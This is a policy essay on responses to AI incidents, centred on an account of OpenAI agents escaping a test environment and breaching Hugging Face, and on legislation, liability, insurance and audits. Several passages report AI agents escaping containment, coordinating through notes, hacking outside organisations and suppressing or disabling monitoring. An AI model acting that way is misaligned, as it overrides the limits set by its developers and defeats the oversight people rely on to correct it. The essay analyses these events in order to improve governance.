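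The cases still show roughly what AI lacks. No international body for AI has the IAEA's combination of technical staff, broad membership and experience with treaties. The cause of an AI incident may be harder to prove than the source of radioactive dust, and the two leading countries are rivals. Any quick agreement after an incident will probably resemble the treaties that followed Chernobyl and require countries to warn one another. Such warnings would still be valuable, particularly if an escaped AI agent could be mistaken for a deliberate attack.

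### The warnings that few people noticed

Officials had several reasons to worry about AI agents before July 2026, but *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay published that August, argues that they missed most of them. After Anthropic disclosed the Chinese espionage campaign in November 2025, Congress held a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. The theft of data from Mexican agencies received little attention, although it affected far more people than the breach at Hugging Face.

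The essay also describes how Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages without being told to. Anthropic reported this in April, deep in a 244-page document. On 1 July the security company Sysdig described JadePuffer, an extortion operation that an AI agent appeared to run from start to finish. Few outlets outside the specialist press covered it.

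According to the essay, the Hugging Face breach got more attention partly because OpenAI itself stressed its importance. It was also easier to understand than most cyberattacks, since a well-known company's AI had escaped and attacked another company. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, gave Kahn and Forlini a different explanation, which was that the breach came after several other events that had alarmed American officials. He thought it might not lead to regulation by itself.

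Ó hÉigeartaigh's explanation fits the events of early 2026 better, because officials had already responded to Mythos. Kahn and Forlini report that the model's ability to find security flaws alarmed people in national security and financial regulation. In June Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to strengthen their networks and invited AI companies to let the government test new models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly ruled out a mandatory licence. So a measured capability had changed policy, though only a little, before any agent attacked Hugging Face.

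### What followed the breach

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. On 3 August a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026) describes further demands for information. Concern was therefore bipartisan from the start, which is unusual in American technology policy.

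At the end of September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the breach can't have prompted it.

The companies also slowed some of their own work. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks. After another OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions in September, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Delays are expensive in a competitive market, so these pauses were more than public relations. But each company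 decided for itself when to pause and when it was safe to resume.

The White House also relied on voluntary measures. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Auditors may find problems, but no law requires the companies to follow their advice.

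The accord partly resembles the response to Three Mile Island. In December 1979 the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares their performance. It worked well enough to inspire an international version after Chernobyl. But the nuclear industry also had a government regulator that could shut down an unsafe plant, while the accord has no such regulator behind it.

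Almost a month before OpenAI's disclosure, House members introduced a bill that would require frontier AI developers to report dangerous activity (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

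Proposals then became much stricter. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three that were under discussion on 4 December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- The FRONTIER Act is the least strict, with no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
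- The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and have them test models before the companies use them internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties.

None of these bills has passed. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it became law, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest weakness. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers have no clear consensus on what a final law should contain, and that Trump has objected to anything that might hinder the industry.

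Public opinion favours some action. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will be able to issue subpoenas, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists many investigations they have promised. But to override a Trump veto, they would need the votes of about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted.

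A court may impose binding requirements sooner. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from those practices (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

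California also seeks $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). If a court counted one violation for each of the 80 incidents that the attorney general says OpenAI had, the total would be $200,000, a trivial sum for the company. The court could count violations differently and reach a much larger figure. Even so, the order for OpenAI to change its practices would probably matter more than the fine.

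The breach has therefore changed the political debate much more than the law. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all predate it. But it is too early to say that the warning failed. Less than five months have passed since OpenAI's disclosure, and Congress took almost eight months to pass new corporate accounting rules after the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. The United States also tightened its rules on synthetic DNA in 2026 without waiting for an engineered outbreak.

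### Could the breach lead to the wrong rules?

Some critics worry more that politicians will draw the wrong lesson from the breach than that they will ignore it. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) argues that OpenAI described a failure of its own controls as proof of its models' power. She uses the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's most impressive claims about itself and so helps advertise its products.

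The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down its systems. A kill switch makes sense if the main problem is an unstoppable machine, but Klonick points out that OpenAI had disabled safeguards and set up its test environment badly, and that no outside body was overseeing the test. She would rather require incident reports, independent audits and security standards for internal tests, and make companies liable for harm to others. A bad rule could also last for decades. Her example is cookie notices on websites, which survive although they do little good.

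The timing of the breach supports her, because OpenAI took nine days to realise that the attackers were its own agents, and a shutdown power can't help until somebody knows what to shut down. The bill also excludes incidents in "structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and applies only to systems that companies offer to others, so it probably wouldn't have covered the breach that prompted it.

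Klonick wrote on 29 July. A month later, outside investigators described how the agents had worked together, which makes it harder to blame the breach on carelessness alone. A company can fix a badly built test environment, but it may not know how to contain its next, more capable model. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

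Her proposals still make sense under either explanation. Audits and incident reports would reveal which companies were careless and whether careful ones were losing control. A power to shut down agents that are still running when they are discovered would be a reasonable addition. The later bills are closer to her list than the first bill was, because they include independent testing. The SAFE AI Act also adds liability and covers internal use.

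### How people come to notice

Incident-reporting laws mostly cover events that have already caused serious harm. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can also count, but only if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Because the Hugging Face breach hurt nobody, a lawyer could argue that OpenAI had no duty to report it under SB 53. New York's law sets a shorter usual deadline of 72 hours, starting in January 2027.

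The EU's code of practice is broader. It gives companies 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment, with shorter deadlines for disrupted infrastructure and cybersecurity breaches. A company could have to report a cyberattack by its own model even if nobody is injured. It is less clear how these duties apply to a research model that the company never sells in Europe.

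Aviation shows why near misses are also worth collecting. In December 1974, a TWA crew descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

In 1976 the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to prevent this kind of failure. Pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes their names and shares what it learns with the whole industry. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty, but crimes and accidents don't qualify.

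AI companies need something similar. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and it found three cases of its models breaking into outside organisations. Meta revealed another case on 6 August. If OpenAI had shared the first notes its agents left for one another in May, its rivals could have looked for the same behaviour two months sooner. Useful reports would cover attempts to leave a test environment, unauthorised contact between agents, and attempts to disable monitoring, whether or not anyone was harmed.

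However, counting such reports can mislead. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests but made only 27 public, according to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP based on NBC's reporting. A rival that reported five might have safer models, run fewer agents or not have looked for problems. Companies should therefore also report how many hours their agents ran and how they searched for problems.

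Lawsuits give companies a reason not to disclose incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes the attorney general citing 80 incidents as evidence of a culture that puts growth before safety. He may be right, but another company's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to look for incidents. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by giving companies legal protection for near misses they report promptly, as aviation does, but not for actual harm or for incidents they hide.

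Serious incidents also need investigators the company doesn't control. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board decides what to examine and can compel people to hand over evidence. It can't punish anyone, and lawyers can't use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so people have less reason to hide their mistakes. The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack had no such powers.

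In November, House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to use its members' contacts in industry and intelligence to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly, according to Lau and colleagues. That could help Congress react faster. But contacts are much less useful than the power to demand records, and members of Congress can't read tens of thousands of agent messages themselves. A permanent board would need its own technical staff and the access to models and training data that METR wants for future investigators. Governments should set it up before the next serious incident, as they did with the IAEA, which was founded 29 years before the Chernobyl disaster.

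## Safeguards that work against many kinds of harm

Some safeguards would reduce several kinds of AI harm at once, which makes them a good investment when nobody knows which kind will come first. By contrast, separating a water utility's pumps from its office network protects the water supply but doesn't help against an epidemic or a coup. Most of the broader safeguards either prepare society for damage or give AI companies a stronger reason to prevent it.

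### Chapman's seven actions

Chapman (2023) recommends seven practical actions. Governments or engineers would have to carry out some of them, but anyone can take part in others.

| Action | Intended effect | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| End digital surveillance | harmful AI loses the personal data it uses to target people | legislators, software makers, internet users |
| Make software secure | AI systems can't gain power by breaking into computers | software companies, legislators |
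| Mistrust machine learning | unreliable systems don't get important jobs | regulators, anyone who buys or uses AI |
| "Fight DOOM AI with SCIENCE! and ENGINEERING!!" | researchers learn how AI systems work and build safer ones | researchers, funders |
| Spurn artificial ideology | feeds lose influence over what people believe | everyone |
| Recognise that AI is probably net harmful | people support shutting systems down | the public, AI ethics and safety organisations |
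| Create a negative public image for AI | companies lose a reason to pay for AI research | campaigners, journalists, the public |

Progress on limiting surveillance has been slow. The United States still has no general privacy law, and a bipartisan attempt to pass one failed in 2024. *People Power and Advancing Rights, Justice, and Democracy in the AI Age*, published by the American teachers' union AFT, calls the early federal safeguards weak and notes that states such as California have gone further. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to use a single request to tell every registered data broker to delete their records. But people also give companies new kinds of data. In most countries, Meta has used conversations with its chatbot to choose advertisements since December 2025. Individuals can protect themselves a little by installing an ad blocker. Fluidity's *Practical Actions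 You Can Take Against AI Risks, and, End Digital Surveillance* (2023) points out that the FBI recommends ad blockers as protection against criminals.

Efforts to secure software have made more progress. Chapman thinks nearly all computer systems are insecure because companies have little incentive to secure them. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of connected products to build in security and fix flaws, or risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The American government has relied mainly on a voluntary pledge.

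Chapman thinks machine learning is unreliable in ways that can't be fixed, and wants people to avoid, regulate and replace it, but companies, armies and government offices have adopted much more of it since 2023. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin has catalogued hundreds of court cases in which someone relied on material that AI had invented. Lawyers have more reason than most people to check their sources, so these cases suggest that a general warning to be careful isn't enough.

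Chapman seriously proposes that AI developers find out what a system is doing while it performs a particular task. He thinks they mostly try variations until something works, without a theory of why it works. Researchers who studied image classifiers found that the networks check for a vast number of simple patterns, such as textures, so they can misclassify a leopard-print sofa as a leopard. This kind of research has grown. In March 2025 Anthropic published a way to trace some of the steps a language model takes to reach an answer, but the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

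Nobody seems to have measured whether more people are rejecting artificial ideologies. But Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on the platform X suggests that people who want to escape an algorithm's influence should switch it off and also review whom they follow.

The last two actions aim to turn people against AI in general. Chapman dismisses hopes of making present systems safe and would shut them down, which no government has come close to doing. He makes an exception for narrow systems built for technical tasks, which he thinks are probably useful and safe. But a campaign against AI in general could do as much damage to a tool that reads X-rays as to a recommender system.

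His argument for bad publicity is also out of date. He believed that most money for AI research came from the advertising industry, which may have wanted mainly to improve its image. Today companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell AI directly, and investors expect them to profit from it. Bad publicity could still work through politics. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd expects AI to become more unpopular as it grows more powerful, which would make governments more willing to slow it down. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna use ridicule to undermine the industry's claims, as they explained in 404 Media's *Ridicule as Praxis (with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna)*. Ridicule is useful against exaggerated marketing, but it could also lead people to dismiss accurate warnings.

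### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much less hostile to AI than Chapman is. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. Unlike Chapman, they would focus on resilience, a society's ability to absorb a harm and recover, whatever its source, which they think is the best protection.

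Narayanan and Kapoor distrust safeguards inside AI models because a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. Someone who asks for a persuasive email to an office worker might be selling printers or trying to steal passwords. A criminal can keep the overall plan in their own software, which sends the model one innocent-looking task at a time. The operators of the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025 used this method. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to be among the people and systems that attackers target. Against fraudulent emails, these would include mail filters, browsers that block fake websites, and staff who can recognise scams.

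They also oppose nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI. The methods for building it are widely known, the cost keeps falling, and criminals can ignore a licensing law. In a May 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make, and they see no such bottleneck for AI. This understates the importance of advanced chips, which only a few companies can manufacture. Governments could probably slow the training of the largest models by controlling chips, but it would be much harder to withdraw abilities already available in models that anyone can download.

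Restrictions could also make a failure bigger. If every business had to use one of three approved models, a flaw in one could expose a third of the economy, much as worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. Fewer outside researchers could study the models and find the flaw. Governments have overreached before. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. It later lifted most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

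Narayanan and Kapoor would instead invest in four kinds of resilience:

- stronger democratic foundations, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- the capacity to understand AI, which requires research on its risks, openness from developers and technical experts in government;
- defences that help whatever AI turns into, such as early warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers and AI tools for defenders;
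- wide access to AI, including models that anyone can download, with several regulators instead of one.

They call the first three "no regret" policies because these would be worthwhile even if their view of AI were wrong. They admit that wide access could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would widen access cautiously and be ready to change course.

Their reassurance about AI agents has not held up as well as their policies. They argue that a system that took its instructions too literally would first misbehave in a minor job, and its owner would then shut it down and redesign it. OpenAI's agents did misbehave in minor ways first, but OpenAI continued its tests, and the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, another company that nobody had decided to trust them with access to.

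The essay's policies don't depend on its reassurance, however. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply published on LessWrong, objects that a gradual start doesn't prove that a technology will stay like earlier ones. But it accepts that the policies may be right, because stronger defences are more urgent if AI is abnormal. People who disagree this much about AI can support the same policies, which is a good reason to begin with those measures. A review on Jotwell, a legal scholarship site, points out that the essay's argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and job losses.

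The main obstacle is that governments seldom pay for resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a president acting alone can restrict an AI company, but preparing hospitals, schools and power grids takes money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action on company transparency, audits or legal protection for safety researchers, even though people on both sides of the debate support all three.

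Resilience and restrictions also depend on each other more than the debate over them implies. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing a model before release could give defenders time to prepare. Without that time, repairs may come too late, but the extra time achieves little if nobody pays for the repairs.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Resilience is too broad an idea for a bank or a ministry to act on directly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes it more specific. The paper takes as given an AI ability and how widely it has spread, and looks for ways to reduce the harm it causes. People can avoid a harmful use, defend against it when it happens, or remedy the damage afterwards. The paper's examples are election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control to AI decision-makers, but fraud is a simpler one.

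In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with people who appeared to be the company's finance chief and other colleagues. They were AI-generated fakes, and the employee sent the fraudsters about $25 million. Several kinds of measure could reduce losses from crimes like this:

- **Avoid:** police arrest the organisers, and companies that sell voice cloning check that the person whose voice it is has agreed.
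- **Defend:** a second employee has to approve large payments after calling the finance chief on a known number, and the bank holds unusual transfers for a day.
- **Remedy:** banks freeze the stolen money before it moves on, and victims get compensation.

The effects multiply:

loss = attempts × success rate × average theft × (1 − share recovered)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that fraudsters make a million attempts a year, succeed in 1% of them, and steal £5,000 each time, for a total loss of £50 million. If police action prevents a fifth of the attempts, better checks halve the success rate, and banks recover 40% of what is still stolen, the loss falls to £12 million. None of these measures would achieve that alone. But if AI then lets the fraudsters make ten times as many attempts, the loss rises to £120 million, more than twice the original loss, even with all three measures in place.

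Society therefore has to keep adapting. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which people identify and assess a risk, develop and test responses, and put them into practice. Whether this limits harm depends on how fast people complete the cycle compared with how fast AI improves. A bank can change its payment checks in weeks, but passing a law usually takes years.

A good remedy can also speed up the other steps. Since October 2024, British banks have usually had to refund people whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so both now have a financial reason to prevent fraud.

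Remedies are much less useful for the worst harms. Banks can return stolen money, but compensation doesn't help someone who has died in an engineered epidemic. For harms that kill, most of the effort has to go into avoidance and defence. Harms that grow over time, such as a long blackout, are exceptions because quick repairs can prevent most of the deaths.

### Why the threat of a lawsuit is too weak

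British banks improved their checks partly because they had to pay for fraud. Tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation from those legally responsible, could give AI developers a similar incentive. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two main weaknesses in American law. Victims have to prove that the developer was negligent, and courts can seldom award punitive damages, the extra payments that punish a wrongdoer.

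Negligence is hard to prove when nobody agrees on what reasonable care would be. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove negligence. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the examples of someone who blasts dynamite or keeps a tiger. They have to pay for the injuries they cause even if they took sensible precautions. Weil would apply the same rule to frontier AI.

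The EU has moved partway towards this. A revised directive on defective products, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, lets people claim compensation for harm from defective software, including AI, without proving negligence. They still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, although courts can presume this in some difficult cases. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

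Strict liability alone would not deter a company from risking a very large disaster, because the company can't pay more than it has. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer worth $100 billion is about to release a model with two dangers.

| | Small incident | Disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Damage | $20 million | $10 trillion |
| Expected damage | $2 million | $100 million |
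| Most the company could pay | $20 million | $100 billion |
| Expected payment | $2 million | $1 million |

The model causes $102 million of expected damage, but the company expects to pay only $3 million. Suppose $30 million of extra safety work would halve both chances. It would prevent $51 million of expected damage, so society would want the company to do it. The company would save only $1.5 million, so it has no financial reason to do the work.

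Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes collecting the missing $99 million in advance, through punitive damages for small incidents connected to the large risk. Only one model in ten would cause the small incident, so to collect $99 million on average, the court would add $990 million to the $20 million in compensation. This would raise the company's expected payments to the full $102 million. The safety work would save the company $51 million and cost $30 million, so the company would pay for it without a regulator having to specify it.

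The Hugging Face breach is the kind of case Weil has in mind. It did modest direct damage but showed that OpenAI could lose control of hundreds of agents. A court that followed Weil's proposal could make OpenAI pay for the chance that a similar escape would have ended much worse.

A court would find it very hard to estimate that chance. If the disaster in the example were ten times more likely, the punitive damages would be $9.9 billion instead of $990 million. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of people with opposing views, the two sides' estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150. A jury would have to choose between experts who disagreed that much.

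Companies might also learn to prevent the small incidents without reducing the large risk. If the developer spent $5 million on a filter that stopped every minor incident, it would avoid nearly all its liability while the disaster stayed as likely as before. Weil acknowledges this problem and would set the damages according to how closely the two risks move together. An agent that escapes from a test would bring high damages, because the developer can mostly prevent such escapes by improving its control of agents, which also makes a disaster less likely, while a chatbot's libel would bring none. Courts would still need technical experts to judge how close the connection is.

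American courts may refuse to award such sums. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and the award in the example is almost 50 times the compensation. A legislature could authorise larger awards, but judges might still strike them down.

Weil described further limits of liability in an article for the Institute for Law & AI. Some dangers might give no warning through smaller incidents, so there would be nothing to sue over until it was too late. And if one company's progress leads its rivals to take more risks, courts can't reasonably hold the first company responsible for what the rivals do. Weil (2024) still argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should be central, because it directly addresses the risks developers impose on other people. He was replying to Matthew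 van der Merwe and colleagues, who would use liability mainly to fill gaps until regulators take over. Their position is more persuasive for the largest risks, where Weil's proposal depends on a probability that nobody can calculate. His is stronger for the incidents that have happened so far, which had identifiable developers and victims.

### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance would partly solve the problem of companies that can't pay damages. At a Harvard talk announced by Harvard College (2026), Weil also proposed requiring developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage required for models with more dangerous abilities. Because insurers would have to pay claims, they would inspect developers and charge careless ones more. A company that couldn't get insurance wouldn't be allowed to operate its model, just as an uninsured driver isn't allowed to drive.

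So far, insurers have tried to limit their exposure to AI liability. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude this liability from some business policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

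Other insurers see a market for AI cover, and in 2025 some at Lloyd's of London began to insure businesses, through a start-up called Armilla, against losses from chatbots and other AI tools that perform badly. Such policies typically compare a system's performance with how well it worked at the start, which suits a customer service bot but doesn't help with a damaged power grid.

Insurers worry most about many claims at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, and each has a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will pay about $100 million in an average year, and between $80 million and $120 million in most years. If all the customers use the same AI model, and a flaw in it would cause all the losses at once, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing in a year and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. The average is still $100 million,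 but the insurer needs a hundred times that amount available to cover the worst case.

American nuclear operators have to buy $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. AI developers could set up a similar fund, which would give each of them a reason to watch the others. But the law also limits the nuclear operators' liability to that total, so the risk of greater damage gives them no further financial reason to be careful. Legislators who copied the fund for AI would do better to leave out the limit.

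### Independent audits

Unlike a lawsuit, which needs a victim, an audit can find a problem before anyone gets hurt. On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law, SB 315 (the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act), will require a developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year to hire an independent third party to check its compliance every year.

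Companies will have plenty of time to prepare. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and DLA Piper (2026) give these dates:

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 53 |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act; Illinois's disclosure statements and whistleblower rules |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's audits and its safety framework for large developers |

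The voluntary White House accord is quicker than the Illinois law, since each company is to hire an auditor by the end of 2026, but Illinois can punish a company for refusing. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For the smallest company that must have an audit, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue. The law's ban on operating a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement is a stronger penalty. DLA Piper describes this requirement as a condition of doing business there.

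Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill, while Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called the audits "all liability and no standards". The complaint has some merit, because a compliance auditor mainly checks whether a company does what the law and its own published plans require. A company with a weak plan can therefore pass the audit and still be dangerous, and promising a great deal makes a company more likely to fail.

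A compliance auditor could have helped with the Hugging Face breach by asking beforehand who had the authority to stop a test and whether anyone had ever used it. Finding out whether the agents were likely to escape would have required technical staff and access to the models. Auditors also have a conflict of interest because the developer chooses and pays them, as Enron did with Arthur Andersen. A state agency could instead assign auditors and charge the developers for them.

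Older audit laws have had mixed results. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a rule requiring employers to publish yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in *Null Compliance* (2024) and found audit reports from only 18. Employers could largely decide for themselves whether the rule applied to them, so a missing report didn't prove a violation. Illinois's revenue threshold leaves companies much less room to make that decision themselves. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms, one of the few audit requirements that cover recommender systems.

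### How the measures compare

Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) sorts policies partly by the harm they address. This is a useful place to start because "safety" covers measures with little in common. A measure's speed also matters, as does whether it would still work after a large improvement in AI.

| Measure | Harms it covers best | How soon it could help | Against far more capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
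| Less personal data | manipulation, fraud, political surveillance | years, because it mostly needs new laws | a little; AI might infer the missing data |
| Secure software | cyberattacks, escaped agents | months for new updates, years for old equipment | partly, if defenders get the same AI first |
| Backup services and emergency supplies | blackouts, epidemics, whatever the cause | months to years | yes for a single shock, much less for repeated attacks |
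| Strict liability with near-miss damages | accidents and misuse with a known developer | soon after a law passes, if companies expect to lose in court | only if small incidents come first |
| Compulsory insurance | moderate losses that don't all happen together | years, because insurers need data | very little |
| Compliance audits | carelessness inside AI companies | 2028 in Illinois | only if auditors can tell when a model is hiding something |

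Backup services and emergency supplies are the best choice when it's unclear which harms to expect, because they work without anyone having to predict the cause or identify who was responsible. But they usually need public money. Liability and audits cost governments far less because developers pay most of the cost.

These measures do little about war. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their essay, American law largely protects the government from lawsuits over combat, and Illinois cannot audit the Pentagon. Insurance and audits would also do little to stop a government that uses AI to take power unlawfully. Courts, legislatures and a free press have to protect against that. Narayanan and Kapoor include these institutions in resilience, but an AI budget is unlikely to fund them.

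Far more capable AI would strain every measure in the table, because each depends on people learning from one failure before the next. If AI systems improved more in a year than they now do in ten, a law that takes effect in 18 months would apply to systems its drafters had never seen. Todd would prefer to spread a sudden acceleration of AI over ten years instead of the 3 to 12 months it might otherwise take. The extra time would help most with slow measures, such as replacing old hospital equipment and training auditors. But hospitals and audit firms would have to start now, because ten years is not long for that work.

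## What caution costs and what haste costs

Slowing AI development gives hospitals, utilities and legislators more time to prepare, but it also delays the cures and income that AI might bring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, yet he calls on AI companies, including his own, to slow down.

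About 60 million people die each year. If AI will eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in 6 million more deaths. The delay would still save lives overall if it reduced the chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people by more than 6 percentage points. This calculation is rough because nobody knows how many deaths AI will prevent or how much a delay would reduce the risk, and a delay might not postpone cures and dangers equally.

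### How long to gamble on growth

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long people should keep using a technology that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes that consumption per person grows at a rate g while the AI runs, and that each year of use brings a probability δ of human extinction. After T years:

consumption = c₀ × e^(gT)

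chance of survival = e^(−δT)

Utility, u(c), measures how good a year of life is for someone with consumption c, where being dead counts as zero. The best T maximizes survival multiplied by utility.

Another year of AI raises consumption by g × c. This is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the benefit of one extra unit of consumption. The same year brings a probability δ of losing u(c) altogether. People should therefore continue as long as:

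δ × u(c) ≤ g × c × u′(c)

Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) shows when to stop:

v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them, so v rises. They should stop using the AI when v reaches g / δ.

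Jones sets the growth rate g at 10%, five times the usual American rate, and δ at 1%, a number he says he made up. People should then stop when v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer.

With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, and v equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of c / c₀. The logarithm has to rise by 4, so consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction in that time is about one in three.

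Economists often assume that extra money loses its value faster than this. They measure how fast with a coefficient that equals 1 for logarithmic utility. If the coefficient is 2, no amount of money can raise utility above a fixed ceiling. Then v equals 7 × c / c₀ − 1, so it reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57%. This takes about 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk of extinction.

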